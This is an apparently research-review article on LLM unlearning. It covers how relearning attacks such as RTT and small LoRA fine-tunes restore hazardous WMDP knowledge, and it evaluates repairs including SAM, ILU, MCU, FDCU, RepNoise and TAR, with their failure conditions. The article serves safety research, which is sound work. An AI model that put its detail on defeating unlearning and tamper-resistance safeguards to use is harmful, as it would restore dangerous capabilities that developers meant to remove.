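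The main results cover only unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retained material by 5% or less, because a developer can make any model forget by damaging it enough. RMU and gradient difference cut accuracy on the forgotten facts substantially, and Random Incorrect Answer cut it less. After RTT, the models unlearned with each of the three methods had more than 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining, on all three pretrained datasets. Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on the Zephyr-7B model that the WMDP team had published with RMU already applied, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

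Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed only because they had to keep the model useful, by letting them do more damage. On the Years dataset, they increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the level of guessing. RTT still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. Even with no retain loss, RTT "often" recovered the facts. The 88% figure comes from the gentler settings, but the harsher ones didn't reliably remove the facts either.

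*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues instead that the 5% allowance was the problem. Across 50 unlearning runs, the same fine-tuning attack usually reversed forgetting when unlearning had disrupted the model's general performance, but forgetting survived when it had not. Robustness could collapse after as little as 0.1% disruption on the retain set. If this is right, Deeb and Roger tested methods at settings that were too disruptive, and gentler unlearning might remove facts rather than hide them. But the evidence from the gentler runs is of the weaker kind, since it shows only that one attack failed.

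The evidence that T and V are independent is also incomplete. To show that T gives no clue to V, an evaluator should fine-tune a model that knows neither set on T and check that it does no better on V. Deeb and Roger did this for Random Birthdays, where such a model reached at most 31.2% accuracy. That is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, and some of the excess may be luck, because they tried several settings and reported the best. They couldn't do the same for the other datasets, which would have required a model that had never read about the 20th century.

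Leaks in the other datasets could therefore explain some of the result, but I find it hard to believe that they explain all of it, at least for Years. In the question about the Spanish king, the wrong options were 1971, 1973 and 1978, and knowing other people's dates doesn't help in choosing the right year.

### Reading a recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarize each test with a ratio:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

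The original model also goes through RTT because fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions can change how well a model handles the format, even without unlearning. A lower rate means that unlearning removed more.

Take an invented case in which the unlearned model scores 62% after RTT and the original scores 70%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. But guessing alone would score 25%, and neither model deserves credit for that part. Subtracting it from both scores gives

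$$\frac{62 - 25}{70 - 25} = \frac{37}{45} \approx 82\%$$

So unlearning removed about 18% of the knowledge that the test can detect, not 11%. The raw ratio is most misleading when scores are low. A model with none of the knowledge left would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%, which would wrongly imply that about a third of the knowledge had survived.

Small differences in accuracy don't mean much either. Deeb and Roger estimate a sampling error of at most about 5.5 percentage points on each accuracy, so the eight-point gap in the example is not much larger than sampling error alone could produce.

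Later studies have kept the split but changed how they measure recovery. *RepSelect* (2026) retrains the model on paraphrases of half the questions, tests it on the other half, and tracks the probability it assigns to the correct answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns against judging a method by how much accuracy rises during the attack. If accuracy goes from 30% to 50% with one method and from 45% to 55% with another, it rises less with the second, but the model ends up with more knowledge. The paper therefore compares methods that have nearly identical accuracy before the attack.

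These results don't show that a model can explain what it has recovered. Feng and colleagues scored relearned models by the most probable option letter and by the most probable answer text. Fine-tuning tended to restore the original accuracy on letters but not on text, particularly after negative preference optimization. Similarly, the prefix attack's score of 53.9% on RMU fell to 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. RTT trains and tests on multiple choice, so a high recovery rate is good evidence that the information is in the weights but weaker evidence that an attacker could extract a usable explanation.

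### The Random Birthdays correction

The first version of the Random Birthdays dataset mistakenly listed some names more than once, with different birthdays. On that version, RTT recovered the facts after unlearning, as it did on the other three datasets, and the first version of the study reported that unlearning had failed on all four.

A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about the duplicate names, so Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique ones and reran the experiments. On the corrected dataset, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer but stayed high for RMU.

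A rate below 35% is about as low as the measure can go. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the unlearned models must have scored below 35% after RTT, compared with 31.2% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. By this test, two fairly crude methods left almost nothing to recover. The results for the three pretrained datasets didn't change.

Deeb and Roger don't treat this as good news for unlearning, because they suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They warn that Random Birthdays makes some methods look more robust than they are on pretrained facts, and they recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining. In the correction in his post, Roger extends the warning to benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add invented facts by fine-tuning, but he stresses that the evidence comes from "n=1" datasets.

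### Pretrained and fine-tuned facts

Unlike the other facts, the birthdays are both random and fine-tuned into the model. A reader of Roger's post asked which difference mattered, and the answer was probably a bit of both. Another reader suggested that a model has to memorize each random birthday in isolation, which would make the birthdays easier to erase and would also stop RTT on T from recovering the facts in V. But the exact dates in the Years dataset are fairly isolated too, and RTT worked about as well on them as on WMDP and MMLU. RTT also recovered birthdays after RMU and in the experiment with the two halves of the network, which fits poorly with the idea that isolation blocks recovery.

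Other researchers have found a similar difference between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) reports that basic unlearning methods seem to do better on fine-tuned knowledge, though it compares two quite different datasets. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge more closely in two models that process images as well as text. They matched real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the models the invented half by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning settings, accuracy dropped sharply on the fine-tuned knowledge within the first pass over the data, but declined much more slowly on the pretrained knowledge. These results show how fast unlearning suppresses each kind of knowledge, but they don't show whether either would survive a relearning attack.

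Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Let $\gamma$ be how far the score on the target knowledge must fall before forgetting counts as successful. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that

$$s_{heldout}(\theta_0) - s_{heldout}(\theta_u) \geq \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

The left side is the loss on other knowledge that the model was supposed to keep, and $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants from the assumptions. Forgetting pretrained knowledge therefore always causes some loss on other knowledge. For fine-tuned knowledge this loss can be zero, because the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Going back is not very helpful, though, if the developer wants to keep the rest of what the fine-tuning taught.

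If fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, much of the evidence for unlearning methods is too favourable. *PULSE* (2025) notes that TOFU and two other common benchmarks, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench, test only knowledge from fine-tuning. Easier removal would be encouraging for a model fine-tuned on classified records, but a single dataset of random birthdays is weak evidence that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove. The book titles that Hu and colleagues recovered are a counterexample, since their model knew TOFU's fictional authors only from fine-tuning.

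## Why a small weight update undoes unlearning, and repairs built on the answer

A little fine-tuning can restore facts that the fine-tuning text never mentions. A toy model illustrates how this could happen.

Suppose a model knows ten hazardous facts. Fact $i$ has a stored strength $s_i$, and all ten share one suppressor $b$. The suppressor can only hold facts back, so it never falls below zero. The model's score for a fact is

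$$z_i = s_i - b$$

and the model gives the right answer when the score is above 2. In the original model every strength is 5 and the suppressor is 0, so all ten facts score 5. A developer can bring every score down to 0 in two ways. Hiding the facts means raising the suppressor to 5 and leaving the strengths alone. Erasing them means lowering all ten strengths to 0. Both models now fail every question, and a quiz can't tell them apart.

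An attacker then trains each model on four of the ten facts. Let every training step raise the strength of each trained fact by 0.1. Each of the four facts also pushes the suppressor down by 0.1, so it falls by 0.4 per step. Six steps have these effects:

| | Facts hidden | Facts erased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppressor | 5 → 2.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Score of the four trained facts | 0 → 3.0 | 0 → 0.6 |
| Score of the other six facts | 0 → 2.4 | 0 → 0 |

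In the first model, all ten facts are back above 2, including the six that the attacker never trained on. In the second, even the four facts the attacker trained on would need 21 steps to return, and the other six would never return.

The same arithmetic suggests why unlearning tends to hide facts rather than erase them. When a developer unlearns all ten facts by gradient descent, all ten push the suppressor up while only one pushes each strength down, so the suppressor accounts for ten elevenths of the unlearning. Hiding the facts is also a smaller change, because it moves one number by 5, while erasing them moves ten numbers by 5 each, a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{10 \times 5^2} \approx 15.8$.

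The toy model explains the attacks that work, but training on some hidden facts doesn't have to restore the others. If each fact had its own suppressor, as in the cases RTT can miss, training on four facts would restore only those four.

### Distance from the original weights

The cleanest experiment on this question used image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) chose models small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set, so they knew how a model that had never seen the data would behave. They trained their main model, ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters), on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. For one experiment's forget set, they picked 500 unusual airplane pictures, because a classifier recognises a typical airplane whether or not that picture was in its training data.

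After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, close to that of the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retained pictures alone. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, but several of the unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. All the models got the same data, which contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the gain must have come from something still in the unlearned weights. Recovery was a bit weaker when the team used new pictures of the same kinds instead of the retained ones, so pictures the model has already trained on seem to restore accuracy better.

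The toy model is consistent with this if the suppressor also slightly suppresses knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Training on that knowledge would then weaken the suppressor and bring back the forgotten facts too. This would fit the claim in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* that resistance vanishes once unlearning disrupts retained knowledge even slightly, but the image experiments don't test this explanation directly.

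Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that predict which methods resist the attack. One is the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$d = \lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

The other is linear mode connectivity. Draw a straight line between the two models,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

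and measure accuracy at points along it. If accuracy stays high all the way, the models are linearly connected. If it collapses in the middle, a barrier separates them.

A barrier separated the retrained model from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights. The attack almost completely reversed SCRUB, an unlearning method that produced a model close to the original, with no barrier between them. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted the attack better.

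The obvious repair is to push the weights away on purpose. The team's weight-distance regularisation minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{retain} - \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2$$

so training earns credit for moving far from the original while it keeps performance on the retained pictures. A cruder version adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained pictures. Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods, among them TAR, which trains against simulated attackers and added no resistance in this setting. A third repair tried to build a barrier directly. It built a high one but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it was less resistant than the other two, so the team considers distance the more reliable predictor.

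The repairs have a cost, since the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They may also need retuning for each model. When the team moved to ResNet-34, which has about twice as many parameters, and kept the old settings, weight-distance regularisation became susceptible to relearning. (The appendix that reports this in the paper's first version also lists the method among the robust ones, which is hard to reconcile.)

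Moving a model's weights far from the original doesn't in itself remove knowledge, though. Reordering the neurons in a layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match produces a model that is far from the original but behaves identically and retains all its knowledge. Distance was a good sign of removal for the methods the team tested, but a developer who optimises for it directly could get plenty of distance without removing much. It is also unclear whether results for 500 pictures carry over to a language model's knowledge of virology, where nobody can say exactly which training documents taught the model what.

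### Directions that many facts share

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Zeguan Xiao and colleagues examined which part of a language model's activations unlearning changes. They ran forget-set text through Llama-3.1-8B and applied principal component analysis to its activations. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, captured the overwhelming majority of the variation, and thousands of minor components shared the rest.

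For each direction $v_k$ the team measured how much of the change from unlearning a relearning attack reversed:

$$\text{Recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

Here $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, and the angle brackets denote the component along $v_k$. If unlearning reduces that component from 10 to 2 and relearning raises it to 9, recovery is $(2-9)/(2-10)$, or about 88%.

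Gradient ascent turned out to change mostly the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less in the minor components. The paper derives both results from a simplified linear model of training, in which

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack lasts long enough to recover 95% of the change along one direction. Along another direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack recovers only 3%.

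Dominant components act roughly like the shared suppressor in the toy model. Most hazardous passages use them, so training on any few passages changes them for the rest. The details specific to a fact lie more in the minor components, which training on other facts barely changes.

The repair, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of an activation before computing the unlearning loss:

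$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and the other $v_k$ are the leading components. MCU can use an existing loss, such as RMU's, with $P(h)$ in place of $h$. Changing the shared directions does little to lower this loss, so training has to change the others.

On its own, MCU made little difference to how much hazardous knowledge models had after an RTT attack. After the attack, an RMU model scored 49.8% on WMDP's biology questions without MCU and 48.7% with it. Across both WMDP subjects and two unlearning losses, MCU lowered the post-attack score by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

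MCU did better when combined with CIR, the method from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*. CIR finds the directions that activations and gradients share across many texts, removes them, and computes each weight update from what remains. With a loss called MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of the network's feed-forward blocks away from their original direction, CIR alone held the relearned cyber score to 37.2%, compared with 55.8% without CIR. Adding MCU lowered the score to 31.6%, so most of the reduction came from CIR.

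Adding MCU to CIR further reduced the rise in accuracy during the attack, from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that improvement comes from a worse starting point, because the model with MCU already scored 25.9% before the attack, compared with 20.2% for the model without it.

One control supports the explanation behind MCU. Xiao and colleagues repeated the cyber experiment but removed 32 random directions, or 32 from the middle of the ranking, instead of the dominant ones. The relearned scores were 37.6% and 36.9%, about the same as without MCU. But on the biology questions, leaving out the average direction $v_0$ made the result worse than CIR alone, so the method depends on details that the theory doesn't determine.

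The theory also implies that minor components eventually come back, though a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps. The paper argues separately that an attacker can't reliably reconstruct these directions even with unlimited steps, because the gradients along them average out across a batch of text. Both arguments rest on simplifications, and an attacker who knows about MCU could choose text and a training method to counter it. The team tested one adaptive attack.

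### Suppressors inside the network

The toy model's suppressor has a fairly literal counterpart in *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). That study traced how individual neurons contribute to an answer and concluded that existing methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which hold the answer back while the neurons that encode it survive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, built on this finding. They measure the contribution of each weight $\theta_i$ to an answer $y$ with

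$$A_i = \theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer given the question. A positive value means that the weight promotes the answer, and a negative one that it works against it. The analogous calculation for the toy model multiplies each number by its effect on the score. A fact's strength then gets $5 \times 1 = 5$, and a suppressor at 5 gets $5 \times (-1) = -5$. Before unlearning the suppressor is at 0 and gets 0, so it is dormant, and unlearning wakes it up.

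*Erase or Hide?* proposes a repair called SSIUU, which adds a penalty whenever weights that already work against the answer change their contribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SSIUU} = \sum_{i:\,A_i<0} \left(A_i^{before} - A_i^{after}\right)^2$$

Li, Li and colleagues' method, FDCU, instead restricts which weights can move. It multiplies each step of the unlearning update by two masks:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{1+\alpha f} \odot \frac{1}{1+\beta h} \odot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{forget}$$

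The symbol $\odot$ denotes weight-by-weight multiplication. The number $f$ is large for weights that matter to retained knowledge, so the first mask protects general ability. The second mask is meant to counter relearning. It sets $h = 1$ for any weight that doesn't promote the hazardous answer and $h = 0$ for the rest, so unlearning has to act mainly on the weights that promote it.

Li, Li and colleagues describe this as prohibiting new suppressors, but with their setting of $\beta = 20$, the second mask still lets through $1/21$ of the update. In the toy model with ten facts, changes to the strengths would then account for about two thirds of the unlearning. With a thousand facts behind one suppressor, the suppressor would still account for nearly all of it. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the mask clearly limits the shortcut without eliminating it.

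The relearning test used LoRA to fine-tune the unlearned models on a random fifth of the forget set. On WMDP's biology questions, a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 37.6% to 52.4%. The FDCU model rose only from 31.9% to 32.5%, but CIR, whose loss FDCU used in these experiments, did nearly as well, rising from 32.4% to 33.4%. Across three models and both subjects, FDCU beat CIR after relearning by less than a point, except in one case where it did slightly worse.

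Better evidence for the second mask comes from a different task, in which the team trained Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests. Relearning reduced the refusal rate from 91.0% to 88.6% with both masks, and from 90.5% to 81.2% without the second. The suppressor account predicts this difference, but refusing a request is different from forgetting a fact, and the account may fit refusals better.

Weight-distance regularisation, as used by Siddiqui and colleagues, pushes the whole model away from its old weights, while the suppressor repairs, CIR and FDCU, try to change as little as possible outside the target. In the toy model, erasing the facts moves the weights further than hiding them, but all the movement is in the strengths, and extra movement elsewhere would only do damage. This suggests that the two approaches may be more compatible than they seem. If so, distance is a side effect of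 good unlearning, and precision is the better aim. However, Shankar and colleagues point out that constrained and localised methods assume that a developer can cleanly isolate the target knowledge, which is only approximately true in large models.

### Flat and invariant solutions

Another two repairs start from the attack. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training technique that other researchers had developed to make models generalise better. It imagines an opponent who can shift the weights by some amount $\delta$, up to a maximum size $\rho$, and trains the model to withstand the worst such shift:

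$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \leq \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta)$$

The forget loss here is low when the model has forgotten. For a small $\rho$ the worst shift points straight up the slope of that loss, so

$$\delta^* \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta)\rVert_2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta+\delta^*) \approx \mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta)\rVert_2$$

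The extra term penalises steepness, so SAM steers training towards a flat region, where a small change to the weights in any direction does not restore the unlearned knowledge.

Researchers applied negative preference optimization (NPO) to Zephyr-7B, with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few samples from the biology forget set. Before unlearning, the model scored about 64%.

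| Samples used in the attack | WMDP biology, NPO | WMDP biology, NPO with SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 43% | 30% |
| 40 | 61% | 50% |
| 60 | 63% | 55% |

SAM helps a lot when an attacker retrains the model on 20 samples, but with 60, about three quarters of what unlearning removed comes back. SAM prepares the model for an attacker who can move the weights only as far as $\rho$, while a real attacker can keep training until the weights leave the flat region. A larger $\rho$ might widen that region, but unlearning worked less well when Fan and colleagues raised $\rho$ tenfold. The unlearned models also lost much of their general ability, with MMLU accuracy falling from about 58% in the original model to 44% after NPO and 42% after NPO with SAM. The team tried four other ways of smoothing the loss, including random noise and averaging the weights during training, and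 SAM did at least as well as all of them in every test.

In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused more on users who fine-tune a model for innocent reasons. They used NPO to remove a collection of BBC news articles from a model, then fine-tuned the model on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Its score for reproducing the articles word for word rose from 2.5 to 57.3, almost back to the original 58.4.

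Their repair, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty computed on an unrelated dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ILU} = \mathcal{L}_{unlearn}(\theta) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathcal{L}_D(w \cdot f_\theta)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model's output and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss on $D$, the derivative is not zero and the penalty applies. The penalty is meant to leave the unlearned model at a stationary point for other tasks, so that later training on them is less likely to undo the unlearning. This is a weak guarantee, since $w$ covers only one way of changing the model and fine-tuning can change billions of weights.

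ILU still worked surprisingly well against fine-tuning on harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues computed the penalty on school mathematics problems alone, then fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on six tasks, only one of which was used in the penalty. Averaged over the tasks and three points during training, biology accuracy was 58% for plain RMU and 35% for RMU with ILU. Using three datasets in the penalty worked no better than using one, and using the forget set made ILU less effective. On another model, ILU matched TAR's resistance to the same kind of fine-tuning in about a sixtieth of the computing time.

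The team explains the result by comparing directions in weight space. After NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the weight change from unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two directions (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). With ILU the cosine was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights nearly at right angles to the unlearning direction. But fine-tuning on hazardous text may not move the weights in the same direction as fine-tuning on arithmetic. Fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised biology accuracy for RMU with ILU from 32% to 46%.

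### How the repairs held up

The table gives one relearning test for each repair. The comparison column shows the result of the same attack on a model without the repair, and the last column shows whether the two 2026 papers, on MCU and FDCU, re-tested another team's repair. Accuracy is measured on WMDP's biology questions in every row except the first.

| Repair | Model | Relearning attack | With the repair | Comparison | Re-tested by another team in the 2026 papers |
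| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight-distance regularisation | ResNet-18 | Retained pictures, with up to 100 forgotten ones | More resistant (scores appear only in plots) | About 50% → nearly 100% for several older methods | No |
| SAM, with NPO | Zephyr-7B | 60 forget-set samples | 26% → 55% | 26% → 63% | Yes, with limited benefit |
| ILU, with RMU | Zephyr-7B | 60 forget-set samples | 32% → 46% | 32% → 64% | No |
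| CIR, with MLP Breaking | Llama-3.1-8B | RTT | 22.1% → 29.7% | 29.9% → 58.8% | Yes, in both (these figures are from the MCU paper) |
| MCU, with RMU | Llama-3.1-8B | RTT | 28.0% → 48.7% | 26.7% → 49.8% | No |
| MCU, with CIR and MLP Breaking | Llama-3.1-8B | RTT | 22.8% → 26.4% | 22.1% → 29.7% (CIR alone) | No |
| SSIUU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LoRA on a fifth of the forget set | 33.5% → 35.2% | 37.6% → 52.4% (gradient ascent) | Yes (these figures are from the FDCU paper) |
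| FDCU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LoRA on a fifth of the forget set | 31.9% → 32.5% | 32.4% → 33.4% (CIR) | No |

After MCU with CIR, the model's accuracy ends at about the level of guessing on knowledge it picked up in pretraining. This is progress over the 2024 methods, whose models kept more than 88% of their accuracy under RTT, but the result comes from the people who designed the method.

SAM did less well in re-tests. Xiao and colleagues found that it sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but inconsistently and often with some loss of general ability. Wang and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the SAM paper, had reported a much better result: NPO with SAM rose only from 44% to 46% after 60 samples. Fan and colleagues' own figures for the same combination, model and number of samples showed a rise from 26% to 55%. Wang's version had forgotten far less before the attack, so the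 two teams were attacking quite different models under the same name.

How well CIR resists relearning depends greatly on the attack. Its cyber score fell from 27.9% to 27.1% in the FDCU paper's test but rose from 20.2% to 37.2% in the MCU paper's RTT test. The models, losses and question sets differ, which may account for part of the difference, but the FDCU paper's attack was also lighter, training small additions to only two of the matrices in each attention block. FDCU's own nearly flat scores come from the same attack.

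## Training a model against simulated attackers

Sharpness-aware minimisation prepares a model for small shifts in its weights. A developer can instead simulate the attack itself, which is often hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, measures how much the copy learned, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would teach the model less next time. Ideally, the final model also resists attacks that the developer didn't simulate.

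Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) developed an early version in *Self-Destructing Models*. Meta-learning looks for starting weights that help a model learn new tasks quickly. They reversed this goal and looked for weights that would make a harmful task hard to learn. In each round, the simulated attacker lowered a loss, and the developer changed the starting weights to raise it. Their experiments used BERT-style models, which are older and smaller and are built to read text but not write it. The task they tried to block was a two-way classification of gender-bias data.

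### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, worried that meta-learning would cost too much computing power on large language models. Their method, RepNoise, has the same goal but skips the simulation. It tries to destroy whatever an attacker's fine-tuning would build on, using a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RepNoise} = \ell_{stability} + \alpha\,\ell_{noise} - \beta\,\ell_{ascent}$$

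The first part is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which protects general ability. The second measures how much the model's activations on harmful text differ from random noise. If those activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text for later layers to use. The third part is gradient ascent on harmful text.

RMU also scrambles activations, but it updates only three layers, while RepNoise works on all of them. This depth seems to matter. Freezing the first ten layers during the defence training removed the resistance, whereas freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

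The main tests measured harmful answers rather than hazardous knowledge. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, which normally refuses harmful requests, on harmful questions with compliant answers, and a classifier scored the new answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). With 10,000 examples and the highest of three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.73, while the RepNoise model's rose from 0.05 to 0.12. RepNoise was the only defence tested that resisted the attack in all six settings, and the model's MMLU score dropped by only one point.

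The paper's appendix is much less encouraging. An attack with a learning rate just under four times the highest in the main tests brought the score to 0.74, as if there were no defence. Training on the 10,000 examples twice at the highest of the original learning rates also defeated the defence. The outcome also depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. At the same learning rate, RepNoise withstood three passes over the data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another. Because the results varied so much, Rosati and colleagues used one standard seed for their main results instead of averaging over several.

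RepNoise also requires the defender to know roughly what data the attacker will use. In the main test, the defender and the attacker trained on the same examples. The defence still worked when the attacker used new examples or new types of harm from the same dataset. But an attack with 100 examples from a different collection of harmful questions raised the score to 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 examples from the defender's dataset.

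Results in another appendix cast doubt on the explanation that RepNoise works by removing information about harmful text. If it did, a simple classifier using the model's activations should be less accurate at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. With the settings used for the main results, the classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.003 on average, which could be chance. A different setting clearly lowered accuracy but gave less resistance to fine-tuning. The resistance may therefore not have come from removing information at all. The test isn't conclusive, because a model could lose information about how to answer harmful inputs and still distinguish them from harmless ones.

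### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues returned to simulated attackers with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which they applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained separate models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

TAR starts from a model that has already unlearned the subject. For this first stage the team used a method called Random Mapping, which assigns every token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector and trains the model to turn its activations on hazardous text toward those vectors, while a second loss preserves its performance on harmless text. The resulting model scores 27.3% on WMDP's biology questions, close to guessing, but the team's fine-tuning attacks bring it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage is meant to fix this. It repeats the following round 750 times:

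1. Pick one of six simulated attackers. For biology, they use three mixtures of training text at two learning rates each. One of the mixtures begins with harmless text and then switches to hazardous text.
2. Fine-tune the model for 64 steps as that attacker would. This is the inner loop.
3. At points along the way (every fourth step, for example), test the attacked model on hazardous text that the attacker didn't train on, and compute which change to the weights would have made the attack less successful.
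4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and apply the combined changes, together with a correction that protects general ability. This is one step of the outer loop.

Testing the model at many points along one attack saves a lot of computing, because each point also serves as the end of a shorter attack. Over the 750 rounds, the developer is solving

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{attack}\left[\mathcal{L}_{TR}\big(attack(\theta);\, D_{TR}\big)\right] + \lambda_{retain}\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta;\, D_{retain})$$

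Here $attack(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $D_{TR}$ is the hazardous text held back for testing. $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attack has failed. The retain loss applies to the weights before the attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{LM}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

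$\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on a harmless passage $x$. The second term works like RMU's retain loss, except that it keeps the activations $h$ close to those of the model produced by the first stage, with weights $\theta_{G_0}$.

Step 3 hides a mathematical difficulty. The developer can only change the starting weights but cares about the weights after 64 steps of someone else's training. Working out exactly how one affects the other means differentiating through the whole attack, which is impractical with billions of parameters. TAR therefore writes the attack as a shift added to the starting weights,

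$$attack(\theta) = \theta + attack'(\theta)$$

and treats the shift as fixed. Any change to the starting weights then carries over unchanged to the attacked weights, so the developer can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. This is a straight-through approximation.

A model with a single weight shows when this approximation is reasonable. Suppose each step of an attack moves the weight 1% of the remaining distance towards the attacker's goal. If the developer shifts the starting weight by 1, the weight after 64 steps shifts by $0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$. The approximation gives a shift of 1, which is in the right direction but about twice too large. If each step covers 10% of the remaining distance, the true shift is $0.9^{64} \approx 0.001$, so the attack ends in almost the same place wherever it starts, and the developer's adjustments have almost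 no effect. The approximation therefore gets worse the further an attack moves the weights, and only experiments can show whether it is good enough for a real model.

### Why raising entropy worked better

The obvious choice for $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$, and the one Henderson and colleagues made, is to try to raise the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this. Like gradient ascent, it can push the loss up without limit. And even when they capped the loss, the model learned to make it spike at the very start of the simulated attack. The loss then fell quickly, so the attacker had a worse starting point but his progress was no slower.

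TAR replaced the attacker's loss with entropy. BLADE also raises entropy, but in the model as it stands, whereas TAR raises the entropy that remains after an attack. With Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 11.76 nats. By the end of training with this loss, entropy stayed high at every step of the simulated attacks.

The resistance lasted well beyond the 64 attack steps simulated in training. In one test, the team fine-tuned the biology model for 1,000 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. A loss of 7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100. The same attack on a model unlearned by a variant of gradient ascent succeeded in under 20 steps. When the team compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer attacks produced longer-lasting resistance, so a developer can increase resistance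 by using more computing power.

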